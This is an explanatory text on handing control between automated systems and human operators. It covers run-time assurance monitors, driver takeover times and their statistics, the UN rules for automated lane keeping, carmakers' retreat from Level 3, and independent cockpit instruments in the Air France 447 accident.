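The crew and ground controllers must also be able to start an abort, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system. For example, they may see a problem that the system's programmed checks do not cover.

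Letting several parties start an action reduces the chance that all of them miss a failure, but it increases the number of false actions. In the fuel-line example, if either the computer or the crew member could close the valve and their errors were independent, together they would miss only 1% of leaks, but the rate of needless closures would rise to about 2.1%. This arrangement would be better than using either one alone whenever the chance of a leak was above about 1%. Designers therefore don't always have to give control to only one of them, although the benefit shrinks if the same bad data misleads both.

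An abort is a last resort. NASA does not count the abort system towards a spacecraft's required failure tolerance, because an abort may save the crew but does not prevent the rocket from exploding.

### Handing the task to a simpler machine

When there is too little time for a human takeover, another machine can take the task. One method, called run-time assurance, checks a complex controller while it is operating. In its basic form, it works like this:

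1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A separate monitor checks whether the action would keep the vehicle within its safety limits.
3. If it would, the monitor lets the action through.
4. If it would not, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.
5. Once the vehicle is safely within its limits again, the complex controller may resume.

The monitor has to switch to the simpler controller while that controller can still recover. If a satellite approaches a space station at 1 metre per second, and its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 metres per second every second, it needs 50 metres to stop. Switching when the satellite is 20 metres away would be too late.

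This method is useful for learned controllers because engineers can verify the monitor and the backup instead of proving that a neural network will always act safely. The safety limits and measurements must also be correct, since a monitor that receives the wrong distance can allow a collision course.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system for simulated satellites. A neural network proposes how each satellite should move, and run-time assurance software passes the action on or modifies it to make it safe. The software enforces 14 constraints, such as limits on motion, power, temperature and distance from other objects. For most of these it adjusts the proposed action, but for some, such as limits on fuel use, it switches controllers. A human operator can set the safety limits and send scripted commands that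 override the network.

The researchers found that the safety software could guide a network towards good behaviour during training. However, unless they penalised the network when the software intervened, the network came to depend on those interventions in risky states. An engineer who later removed this backup could therefore be left with a less safe main controller. The researchers left tests of how well operators work with the system to future studies.

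The Space Shuttle's simpler backup was conventional software. During launch and re-entry, four of the five main computers ran the same primary flight software, and the fifth ran the Backup Flight System, which a different company had written. If the primary software failed, the commander or pilot could engage the backup by pressing a button on the hand controller. This approach, called dissimilar redundancy, made it less likely that both systems would contain the same programming error.

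The Shuttle's crew had to choose between the primary and backup software because a disagreement between the two would not show which was wrong. No crew ever needed to engage the backup in flight, but it added complexity, and a timing mismatch between the two systems delayed the first launch in 1981.

Even a backup with a different design can fail along with the main system if they share a part. NASA gives the example of power cables that run through the same conduit, so that one cut disables both systems. A simpler backup may also perform worse. Russia's Soyuz spacecraft can return to Earth on a basic ballistic path if its main orientation control fails. When a fault forced the Soyuz carrying the International Space Station's Expedition 6 crew into this mode, the backup got them to the ground, but short of the target. The recovery teams did not have an accurate location, so the crew had to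 wait in what NASA calls a survival situation. Engineers later added a location system.

### When a driver does not take over

In a car, the simpler option is usually to stop. The actions that bring an automated vehicle to a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped in its lane, are called a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the driver at the roadworks does not respond to the chime, the car might switch on its hazard lights, slow down and stop in its lane. A more capable system might find a gap and pull onto the hard shoulder. A spacecraft's safe mode has a similar purpose.

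Inagaki (2018) presents a comparison of four takeover messages that he made with Sheridan. From worst to best, they ranked them as follows:

| Message to the driver | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|
| Take over now; the automation is switching off | Nobody controls the car almost immediately |
| Take over within a set time | Nobody controls the car when the time runs out |
| Take over within a set time, or refuse | Nobody controls the car, unless the driver has actively refused |
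| Take over; the automation will stay on until you do | The car heads for a minimal risk condition |

Their ranking comes from a calculation of expected value. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 10 units, an automatic stop is worth 5, and an uncontrolled car is worth −1,000. If 5% of drivers do not respond, a system that switches off after the set time has an expected value of −40.5. A system that stays on and stops the car when the driver does not respond has an expected value of 9.75.

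The calculation assumes that drivers respond equally often to the second, third and fourth messages. Some might respond more slowly if they know that the car will stop by itself. But with these numbers, even if nobody responded to the fourth message, its value would be 5, which is better than −40.5.

Inagaki concludes that a Level 3 car that switches off when the driver's time to take over runs out is an irrational design. He was criticising the 2016 version of SAE's definitions, but the 2021 version allows some automated fallback at Level 3. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, requires a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond. Inagaki's conclusion relies on an automatic stop being much safer than an uncontrolled car, which depends partly on where the car stops.

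### Stopping in a live lane

A stationary car can be very dangerous on a fast road. At 100 km/h on a dry road, an approaching driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs almost 100 metres to stop, and a heavy lorry usually needs more.

Two fatal crashes in the United States in October 2025 show the danger of stopping on a motorway. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) summarises reports by the news site Electrek, which matched the crashes to Tesla's filings with the US regulator. On 6 October, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a Florida motorway at about 9.25 p.m. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry. On 31 October, another Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m., and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died.

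According to the filings, each car was stationary with a driver assistance system verified as engaged. Tesla redacted the descriptions of the crashes and the software versions as confidential business information, so the public record does not show why the cars stopped. A fallback might have stopped them, but so might a false detection, another fault or an action by the driver. The crashes are therefore not evidence that a minimal risk manoeuvre failed. Two cases also do not show how often such stops happen or how many crashes automatic stops prevent.

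A stationary car can still be in serious danger. Stopping in the lane may be reasonable on a slow city street, or when the car has lost so much of its sensing or steering that moving further would be worse. On a motorway at night, the hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop, but the automation has to find it, check for traffic beside and behind the car, and steer across one or more lanes. If the fault affects the cameras or software needed for those tasks, the car may have to stop where it is or keep moving slowly while it waits for the driver.

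## How long a takeover takes

A car keeps moving while its driver prepares to take over, so its designers need to know how long that will take. Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first control action. If there is no request, it starts at the critical event, such as an obstacle coming into view. The time budget starts at the same point and ends when it is too late to act. The driver at the roadworks has a time budget of just under eleven seconds.

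### From the chime to the first steering movement

The driver with the book has to do roughly six things:

1. Hear the chime and recognise it as a request to drive.
2. Look up at the road.
3. Understand the scene: the lane is closed, and a van is coming up on the left.
4. Choose between braking and changing lanes.
5. Put down the book and return hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals.
6. Steer or brake.

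These stages overlap. The driver may drop the book before looking up, or reach for the wheel while still working out where the van is.

Researchers disagree about whether thinking or movement takes up more of the takeover time. Wintersberger, Green and Riener, in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, cite a 2015 experiment in which thinking took up more. They expect movement to matter more as automation improves and drivers start to eat, play games or turn their seats around. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, report a later experiment that supports them. Drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the takeover request, and the delay was longest when their arms had far to move.

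Studies also measure takeover time to different endpoints. Many measure until the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10% of its travel. Others measure until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. A driver who grips the wheel after 1.5 seconds and first steers after 3 could therefore have a takeover time of either 1.5 or 3 seconds.

Neither figure shows when the driver is properly in control. Wintersberger and colleagues call a handover "sufficient" once the driver is physically able to drive, and "full" only once the driver also has complete situation awareness. Most studies measure the sufficient handover.

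### What 129 studies found

The largest review of takeover times, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 129 studies published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants. Those studies reported 520 mean takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions.

The average of these means was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers about 76 metres. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and much of that range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. The highest mean came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so its drivers had no reason to hurry. In another experiment, drivers who only had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average.

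Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences that such comparisons found:

| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without a task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
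| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers with a longer time budget take over more slowly because they use the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their seats first. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast drivers can respond from how fast they are motivated to respond, and they advise designers against treating a low mean takeover time as a goal in itself.

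The handheld device is a clearer problem. A car at 100 km/h travels 37 metres in the extra 1.33 seconds, and the driver gains nothing from the delay. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and they suggest a mounted display instead.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may drive more cautiously and take over promptly even when they don't strictly have to.

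Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 means. In the baseline case, a Level 3 car gives an audible request in an urgent situation, with no other traffic to consider, while the driver does a visual task without holding anything. The predicted mean takeover time is 2.15 seconds. It rises to 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a device, and to 2.58 seconds if the driver has to consider other road users. The model multiplies these effects, so the two together give about 3.25 seconds.

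### What the average leaves out

The 520 means have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures how much the group averages differed from one another. It does not measure how much individual drivers differed, because averaging hides each group's fastest and slowest members. A group with a mean of 2.7 seconds might include a driver who took 7 seconds.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) lists the results of a 2016 experiment with 12 combinations of age, phone use and traffic. Mean takeover times for the groups ranged from 2.41 to 3.70 seconds, and the standard deviation among drivers within each group ranged from 0.88 to 1.44 seconds.

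Almost all the data come from driving simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so people may feel less urgency and respond more slowly than they would on a road. Other features of the experiments make the measured times too short. In 92 of the studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many of them had practised a takeover minutes earlier, whereas a driver on a real motorway may not have done one for months. The averages also exclude participants who never responded.

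Liang and colleagues calculated a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars that four manufacturers had reported, and they contrast it with the 2.72 seconds from the earlier review. Manufacturers usually put trained test drivers in such cars and pay them to watch the road, so the gap may be due more to attention and training than to the use of simulators.

### Newer reviews

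A newer meta-analysis by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis covers 51 studies of takeovers at Levels 2 and 3, according to NRSO, the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens. *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, Sekadakis's doctoral dissertation, gives the equation for predicting a study's mean takeover time. Each extra second of time budget adds 0.11 seconds to the predicted time, and Level 3 adds 0.31 seconds compared with Level 2. A head-up display, which projects information onto the windscreen, subtracts 0.93 seconds.

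In both meta-analyses, drivers took longer to take over when they had more time, and were faster when they received a request. But the request's effect is 4.1 seconds in the equation, about seven times the 0.58 seconds in the older review.

Zhang and colleagues found that urgent situations shortened takeover times and that traffic lengthened them. The newer equation has both effects reversed. Urgency adds 2.3 seconds to the takeover time, and each step up in traffic volume subtracts 0.7 seconds.

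Different definitions may explain part of the conflict over urgency. Zhang and colleagues classed a situation as highly urgent mainly when the driver had eight seconds or less before a collision. The newer equation has a separate term for the time budget, so its urgency term captures whatever else the urgent scenarios had in common, such as harder manoeuvres. Traffic could plausibly lengthen or shorten takeovers, since it gives drivers more to check but may also keep them more alert. Comparisons across studies cannot settle this, because the studies differ in many respects at once. Zhang and colleagues' within-study comparisons are better evidence of cause, but few of them varied traffic.

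### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

Drivers can take over quickly but badly. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering, more weaving within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. This does not mean that quick responses cause crashes, because an obstacle that appears late both forces drivers to respond quickly and leaves them little room. Karimi (2025) describes the same trade-off in the wider research, where a short time budget usually makes takeovers faster but worse.

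In a simulator experiment in Sekadakis's dissertation, the interface with slower takeovers led to safer driving, so takeover time alone was a poor way to compare the interfaces. Drivers used either a basic interface or one called HADRIAN, which combines visual, sound and vibration signals, tracks drivers' eyes and detects when their hands are off the wheel. With HADRIAN, drivers noticed the request to take over sooner but took longer to complete the takeover. They were also less distracted and came dangerously close to other vehicles less often.

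Drivers also differ in what they do after taking over. Sekadakis sorted the simulator drives into three patterns:

- **Passive and slow:** a long takeover, then gentle changes of speed.
- **Nervous and moderate:** an average takeover time, then abrupt braking.
- **Normal and quick:** a short takeover, then smooth adjustments.

The quick drivers were smoother than the moderate ones, so within a single experiment, speed and quality can go together.

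Data on how well drivers take over are much scarcer than data on how quickly they do it. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator papers. All of them reported takeover times, but only nine reported the time to collision (how long until impact if nothing changed) and eight the number of drivers who crashed. Simple experiments in basic simulators, with no distracting task, tended to have both shorter takeovers and fewer crashes, so a carmaker that relied on them would overestimate how quickly and safely drivers take over.

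The time until the driver has stable control is even harder to define. Wintersberger and colleagues suggest watching for the driver to scan the road and mirrors fully, or for steering and speed to settle. They propose a threshold for the start of stable control but list its end point as still to be decided. Without an agreed end point, researchers cannot pool results as they have for the first steering movement.

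### When the automation lets go

The vehicle's own movement can make stable control harder to regain. In a well-trimmed aircraft, the forces balance and the pilot can fly straight without pushing or pulling on the controls. If ice or a failed engine upsets the balance, an autopilot can hold the aircraft straight by applying a steady force to the controls. When the autopilot disconnects, that force disappears, the controls jolt, and the aircraft starts to roll or pitch before the pilot acts.

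When they took over, the pilots of the ATR-72 near Chicago had to stop a sharp roll, which is much harder than holding an aircraft level. A takeover time that would be harmless in balanced flight can be too long when the aircraft is already rolling.

Pilots can sometimes respond faster than the drivers in these studies, as they must when an engine fails during take-off. Unlike a driver reading a book, they are already at the controls, expect that a failure might happen, and have rehearsed the decision.

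A car on a bend presents a milder version of the autopilot problem, because the automation is holding the wheel at an angle. If it releases the wheel suddenly, the car begins to straighten towards the edge of the lane. Wintersberger and colleagues note that most studies switch control over instantly, and they suggest testing gradual transfers, perhaps at different rates for steering and speed. A gradual transfer would avoid the jolt, but the driver and the car would briefly both be steering, and it only works if the automation can still be trusted with part of the driving.

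### How much time to allow

The time budget has to cover the takeover itself and the manoeuvre that follows. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, write this as:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left to steer around the obstacle or stop, plus a margin for error in the prediction. The review lists 11 studies that recommended time budgets, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten that also reported takeover times, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds. The driver's first action therefore comes less than a third of the way through the recommended time.

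Even these recommendations may be too low. In eight of the 11 studies, researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested. One team tested 4 and 7 seconds and recommended 7, and another tested 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and recommended 15. An experiment that stops at 7 seconds cannot show whether 10 would have been better. Researchers often use 7 seconds for distracted drivers, although drivers still had poor situation awareness in the 2013 experiment that helped to establish that figure.

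A warning can also come too early. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and go back to reading. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, then worsen when it becomes needlessly long. They describe this pattern only qualitatively and do not say at what length results start to worsen. They favour adaptive budgets, in which the car estimates how long the driver will need and times the request to match. A driver holding a phone would get an earlier request than one watching the road.

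An adaptive budget only helps if the car detects the problem early enough. At 130 km/h, the car must recognise a closed lane 361 metres away to allow a ten-second budget. If it brakes gently as it sends the request, slowing by 2 metres per second every second, it covers about 261 metres in that time. The car can use its map to anticipate a predictable limit, such as the end of a motorway, but for a load that has just fallen off a lorry, the budget may depend on how early the sensors can detect it.

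Sekadakis put his simulator results into a traffic model of a 50-kilometre stretch of the Athens–Thessaloniki motorway. Takeovers reduced the time gaps between vehicles however much time drivers had to take over, most strongly near lane closures and merging lanes. Cars are also likely to hand back control in these places, so several drivers may be taking over close together.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

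The average takeover time can look reassuring even when some drivers are far too slow. Takeover times usually have a long right tail, because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but a few people take several times as long as the rest. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape.

Suppose that one group's times are lognormal, with a mean *m* of 3 seconds and a standard deviation *s* of 1.5 seconds. The bell curve for the logarithm then has these parameters:

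σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = 0.223, so σ = 0.472

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 = 0.987

The natural logarithm of 7 is 1.946, which lies (1.946 − 0.987) / 0.472 = 2.03 standard deviations above the centre. About 2.1% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same calculation for other times gives:

| Time since the request | Drivers who have not yet acted |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 9.4% |
| 7 s | 2.1% |
| 10 s | 0.3% |
| 15 s | 0.01% |

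Half of these drivers respond within 2.7 seconds, but in a million takeovers with a seven-second budget, about 21,000 drivers would not have touched the controls by the time it ran out. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would give about 3,800, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve.

Drivers also need time to use the controls. Liang and colleagues describe a study that tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that at least 4 seconds were needed to keep collisions below its target rate. With a ten-second budget and a four-second buffer, the driver has to act within six seconds, and about 4.4% of this group would be too late.

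Speeding up the slowest drivers helps much more than lowering the average takeover time. If the mean fell from 3 to 2.7 seconds and the standard deviation stayed at 1.5, the share of drivers who take longer than 7 seconds would fall only from 2.1% to 1.8%. If the mean stayed at 3 seconds and the standard deviation fell to 1, the share would drop to about 0.3%. A louder chime that saves every driver a fraction of a second may do less for safety than a camera that detects the few who are starting to fall asleep.

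The example is optimistic in one respect, because it uses a lognormal distribution, in which every driver eventually responds. A driver who is asleep or unconscious may not. If one driver in 200 never responds, the failure rate can't fall below 0.5% however long the car waits. Extending the time budget from 10 to 15 seconds would then reduce failures only from about 0.8% to 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from such extreme cases, and that their averages can't show what time budget is safe.

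### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Because some drivers will always be too slow to take over, the rules for Level 3 cars do not rely on the driver alone. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, according to the UN treaty record, and originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself when the driver fails to respond.

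The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand. It distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. As soon as the demand begins, the car must switch off whatever the driver is watching on its built-in screens, but a book or a handheld phone can still distract the driver.

If the driver doesn't take over, the system must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which the regulation calls a "minimum risk manoeuvre". Until then it has to keep driving and manage every situation, including failures. It must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any operating speed. An approved car at the roadworks would therefore have to stop before the cones even if the driver kept reading.

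If avoiding a sudden hazard would take braking of 5 metres per second squared or more, the regulation requires the system to perform an emergency manoeuvre itself rather than rely on the driver. Braking that hard from 130 km/h to a stop takes about seven seconds and 130 metres. The car could have almost stopped by the time the slowest 2% of drivers in the example had touched the controls.

All of this depends on the system detecting the problem. The regulation requires the system to check itself continuously for failures and loss of sensor range, but a failure it doesn't detect would trigger neither a transition demand nor a manoeuvre.

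In June 2026, a UN forum adopted global rules that go beyond lane keeping. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a new approval regulation, number 185, for cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. UN News reported that the rules would take effect about a month after adoption. The forum also amended roughly 90 existing regulations to cover automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals, in which no passenger could take over.

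The new rules require manufacturers to record safety data and report how their systems perform on the road. If those records include takeovers, researchers could finally measure how long ordinary drivers take to resume control in real traffic. The FIA expects regulators to refine the rules as the technology matures.

### Carmakers retreat from Level 3

While regulators were writing rules for Level 3, the two carmakers that had led the way in Europe stopped offering it on their flagship models. Mercedes won German approval for its Drive Pilot system at the end of 2021 and brought it to Nevada and California in 2023. *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a version that worked only up to 64 km/h, in congested motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather, and on roads with detailed maps. It cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United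 States. Neither the S-Class that Mercedes launched in January 2026 nor the updated EQS offers it.

BMW has also left its Level 3 system out of the updated 7 Series. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that the company blames weak demand but is continuing development. According to 蔺, Stellantis has shelved a system that it declared ready in February 2025 but never brought to market. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, from the German trade magazine Autohaus, describes Mercedes and BMW's departure as a farewell "for now". Volkswagen and General Motors still plan eyes-off systems for 2027 and 2028.

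Carmakers give mostly commercial reasons. Drivers rarely met the conditions for using the systems, and manufacturers had to pay for extra validation and accept liability while the system was driving. But the conditions were narrow partly for safety. Soares and colleagues note that carmakers had limited Level 3 to slow traffic to keep reasonable safety margins. At 64 km/h a car covers 178 metres in ten seconds, about half as far as at 130 km/h, and stopping in a traffic jam is much less dangerous than stopping on a fast road.

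Mercedes now plans to skip Level 3 and introduce Level 4 in production cars after 2030. Meanwhile, it is promoting its Level 2 system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, which also works on city streets. BMW is turning to more capable Level 2 assistance too.

A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, and in the model by Zhang and colleagues, Level 2 lowers the predicted mean takeover time from 2.15 to 1.62 seconds. But a Level 2 system may not request a takeover when it makes a mistake, so the driver has to notice the error first. Guy Mangiamele, who directs the vehicle testing firm AMCI Testing, says in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* that Tesla's system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before it gets something wrong. At 60 miles an hour, that is 8 to 17 hours of driving without an error.

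## Information that does not depend on the failed system

A driver who takes over from a faulty car can see the road through the windscreen. This view does not depend on the car's software or power supply, so the driver can see traffic cones even if the car has classified them as harmless. A pilot in cloud and a cosmonaut steering a cargo craft by remote control have no such view. They have to rely on instruments and screens, some of which may get their data from the system that has just failed.

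They therefore need an independent information source, whose sensor, processing, power and display do not fail with the automated system they are checking.

### What the operator has to find out

The operator first needs to know where the vehicle is and how it is moving. For a pilot, this includes height, speed, direction and attitude (the angle of the nose and wings to the horizon). A pilot in cloud cannot reliably judge attitude by feel, because the inner ear produces the same signals in a long, steady turn as in level flight.

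The operator also needs to know what the automation is doing. The crew of the ATR-72 near Chicago lacked this information when their autopilot disengaged. In the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, design rule 25.1329 for large aircraft requires the cockpit to show the autopilot's current mode, including any change the system makes by itself. The position of the selector switch does not meet this requirement because it shows only what the pilot requested. When the autopilot disengages, both pilots must get a visible and audible warning that they cannot confuse with any other.

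Finally, the operator must know whether their own inputs are taking effect. A display that only repeats the command can mislead them. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a light went out when the control system signalled a valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the dark light to mean that it had closed, and the reactor lost cooling water for over two hours. A sensor on the valve would have shown that it was open.

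### How one shared layer defeats a check

Information about the world passes through several layers before it reaches the operator, and the operator's response passes through one more. Two sources of information are fully independent only if they share none of these layers.

| Layer | What it does | Example of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Measures something | Dirt on one camera spoils both the car's steering and the video feed |
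| Processing | Turns measurements into a speed, position or object | Two computers run the same faulty program |
| Power | Keeps the equipment running | One blown fuse turns off the autopilot and the backup display |
| Display | Shows the result | A frozen screen shows old readings from every source |
| Command path | Carries the operator's input to the engines, wheels or control surfaces | The operator's commands pass through the failed computer |

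A single shared layer can defeat the check, as in NASA's example of two systems whose power cables run through one conduit. The command path also matters because an operator with perfect information can still do nothing if the failed computer has to approve every command.

Two sources can also fail together if they are too close to each other. Aircraft measure airspeed with pitot tubes, small forward-facing tubes that capture the pressure of the oncoming air. Where an aircraft needs duplicate airspeed indicators, rule 25.1323 requires their pitot tubes to be far enough apart that one bird cannot damage both.

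Some instruments depend on each other in ways that are hard to see from the cockpit. Flying's *Avionics Systems Issues* describes the compact attitude sensors in many modern light aircraft, which are cheaper but less accurate than older gyroscopes. Software therefore corrects them with data from other sources, such as GPS or the airspeed system. If a sensor loses its only source of correction, the attitude display can fail too. A pilot who checks a suspicious airspeed against the attitude display may then be comparing two readings that depend on the same blocked tube. Garmin's G1000, a widely used cockpit system, reduces this risk by drawing on GPS, air data and a magnetic sensor.

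Whether a source of information is independent also depends on the fault. A second camera on the same bumper can reveal a cracked lens on the first, but it is little help in fog, which obscures the view of both. Radar works in fog, but a collision that bends the bumper may misalign the radar and both cameras. To judge independence, an engineer has to name a particular fault and trace what it would affect.

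### When two sources disagree

If one instrument shows 275 knots and another shows 180, the difference does not show which is wrong, but past reliability can help. Suppose instrument A is wrong once in 1,000 readings and instrument B once in 100, and their errors are independent:

P(only A is wrong) = 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099

P(only B is wrong) = 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999

When exactly one of the two is wrong, it is B about 91% of the time. If they were equally reliable, the pilot could only guess. Even a 91% chance of choosing correctly is uncomfortable when the wrong choice could make the aircraft stall, meaning that its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

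When two sources disagree, a third can help identify the wrong one if it is independent of both. Many systems use the median, or middle value. With airspeed readings of 275, 274 and 60 knots, the median is 274, so the one wrong reading does no harm. But if ice blocks two of the three pitot tubes, the readings might be 275, 62 and 60, with a median of 62. A computer that rejects the odd one out would then discard the only correct value.

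BEA's final report on the loss of Air France flight 447 describes how the Airbus A330 guards against this. The main flight control computers normally use the median of three airspeeds. If one strays too far from the others, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two diverge, the computers reject them as well. A separate check looks for a fall of more than 30 knots within one second in the speed the computers are using. An airliner in cruise cannot slow down that quickly, so the check can detect that several pitot tubes have iced up together, even if their wrong readings agree.

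The computers can use this check to detect a wrong airspeed reading, but not to find the correct airspeed. At a known weight and altitude, an aircraft held at a given nose angle and engine thrust will settle at a predictable speed. Neither the angle nor the thrust reading needs a pitot tube, so pilots can set both to known values and fly safely for a while without an airspeed reading.

### Standby instruments in aircraft

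Rule 25.1333 requires at least one display of the information essential to safe flight, including attitude, direction, airspeed and altitude, to remain available after a failure without any action by the pilots. This applies to any single failure, and to any combination of failures that the manufacturer has not shown to be extremely improbable. The captain's instruments must also be able to run from systems independent of those at the other crew stations.

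Standby instruments are the usual way to give pilots information that does not depend on the failed system. Older airliners have a small mechanical gyroscope, altimeter and airspeed dial near the centre of the panel. Newer ones often combine these on one small screen. US operating rules for large airliners require a third attitude indicator that works independently of the other two and keeps running for at least 30 minutes if the aircraft's generators fail.

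Under rule 25.1331, each required instrument that needs power must have a second supply. According to AviationPros' *Broken Instruments, Can It Fly?*, secondary displays may meet this requirement. The instrument must also show visibly when it is not getting enough power, so that a pilot does not trust a gyroscope that is slowing down.

The FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), an advisory circular on electronic cockpit displays, gives example ratings for how dangerous different failures are. For attitude, they include:

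| Failure | Rating |
|---|---|
| The standby display is misleading | Major |
| All the primary displays are lost | Major to hazardous |
| One primary display is misleading | Hazardous |
| One primary display is misleading and the standby has failed | Catastrophic |
| Both primary displays are misleading | Catastrophic |

Losing every primary display is less serious than having one misleading primary display and a failed standby. If the primary displays go blank, the pilots know to use the standby. In the second case, one primary display is still correct, but the pilots may not be able to tell which. The FAA gives the same reason in its ratings for airspeed and altitude.

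### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot tubes. The autopilot disconnected and handed the aircraft to two co-pilots while the captain was resting. Less than four and a half minutes later, the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The automation was conventional software with no learned model.

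A computer calculates airspeed from the difference between the total pressure in the pitot tube, Pt, and the static pressure of the surrounding air, Ps. At low speeds, the relation is roughly:

airspeed = √(2 × (Pt − Ps) / air density)

Ice inside the tube can bring Pt close to Ps, so the calculated speed falls sharply while the real speed hardly changes. The speed on the captain's display fell from about 275 knots to 60. By this formula, the measured pressure difference had dropped to about 5% of its earlier value.

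The A330 had three sets of probes, each feeding its own computer. The standby instrument did its own calculation but used the same probes as the third computer. This protected the pilots against a broken probe or a failed computer, but not against weather that affected every probe. According to BEA, the left display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby for 54 and the right display for at most 61.

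Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of the pilots said that they had lost the speeds. The computers had detected that the speeds conflicted, but they displayed only messages about the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of some automatic protections. The pilot who was not flying spent time reading aloud these messages, none of which identified the airspeed fault.

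About this time, the pilots also switched the source of the right-hand display to the third computer. This was reasonable, but the original source was about to recover, so the switch kept the wrong speed on the display for longer. The right-hand display and the standby now also depended on the same probes, so agreement between them would have been little evidence that either was correct.

The pilot flying had meanwhile pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never mentioned it. BEA lists several possible reasons, including two brief warnings at the start that may have seemed false and another alarm that had been sounding for most of the previous 46 seconds.

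The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, may have made the stall warning harder to believe. The bars vanish when the guidance computers lack valid data and reappear automatically when enough of it returns. They came back four seconds before the long stall warning, in a mode set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. BEA thinks the pilot may have followed them. Their return could also have made them look trustworthy, although following them meant raising the nose when he needed to lower it.

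The second was a hidden link between the stall warning and the airspeed. The warning depends on separate sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. But the computers treat those sensors' readings as invalid when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots. As the stall deepened, the measured airspeed fell below that limit and the warning stopped, although the angle of attack was over 40 degrees. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced the warning.

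The pilots had no direct display of the angle of attack. BEA recommended that European and US regulators consider requiring one, because it would let a crew recognise a stall quickly. The pilots also lost track of whether their inputs were working. One said he had no control of the aircraft at all, but the flight recorder showed that the control surfaces had moved as commanded throughout the flight.

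Better information might not have saved the flight. All three airspeed readings were briefly correct about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but the pilots still did not recognise the stall. They also had attitude and thrust displays that did not depend on the blocked tubes, and the airline had a procedure for flying by those displays. BEA also blames surprise, poor coordination and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. Still, the displays helped the pilots least in the first minute, when they most needed a clear message that the airspeeds were unreliable.

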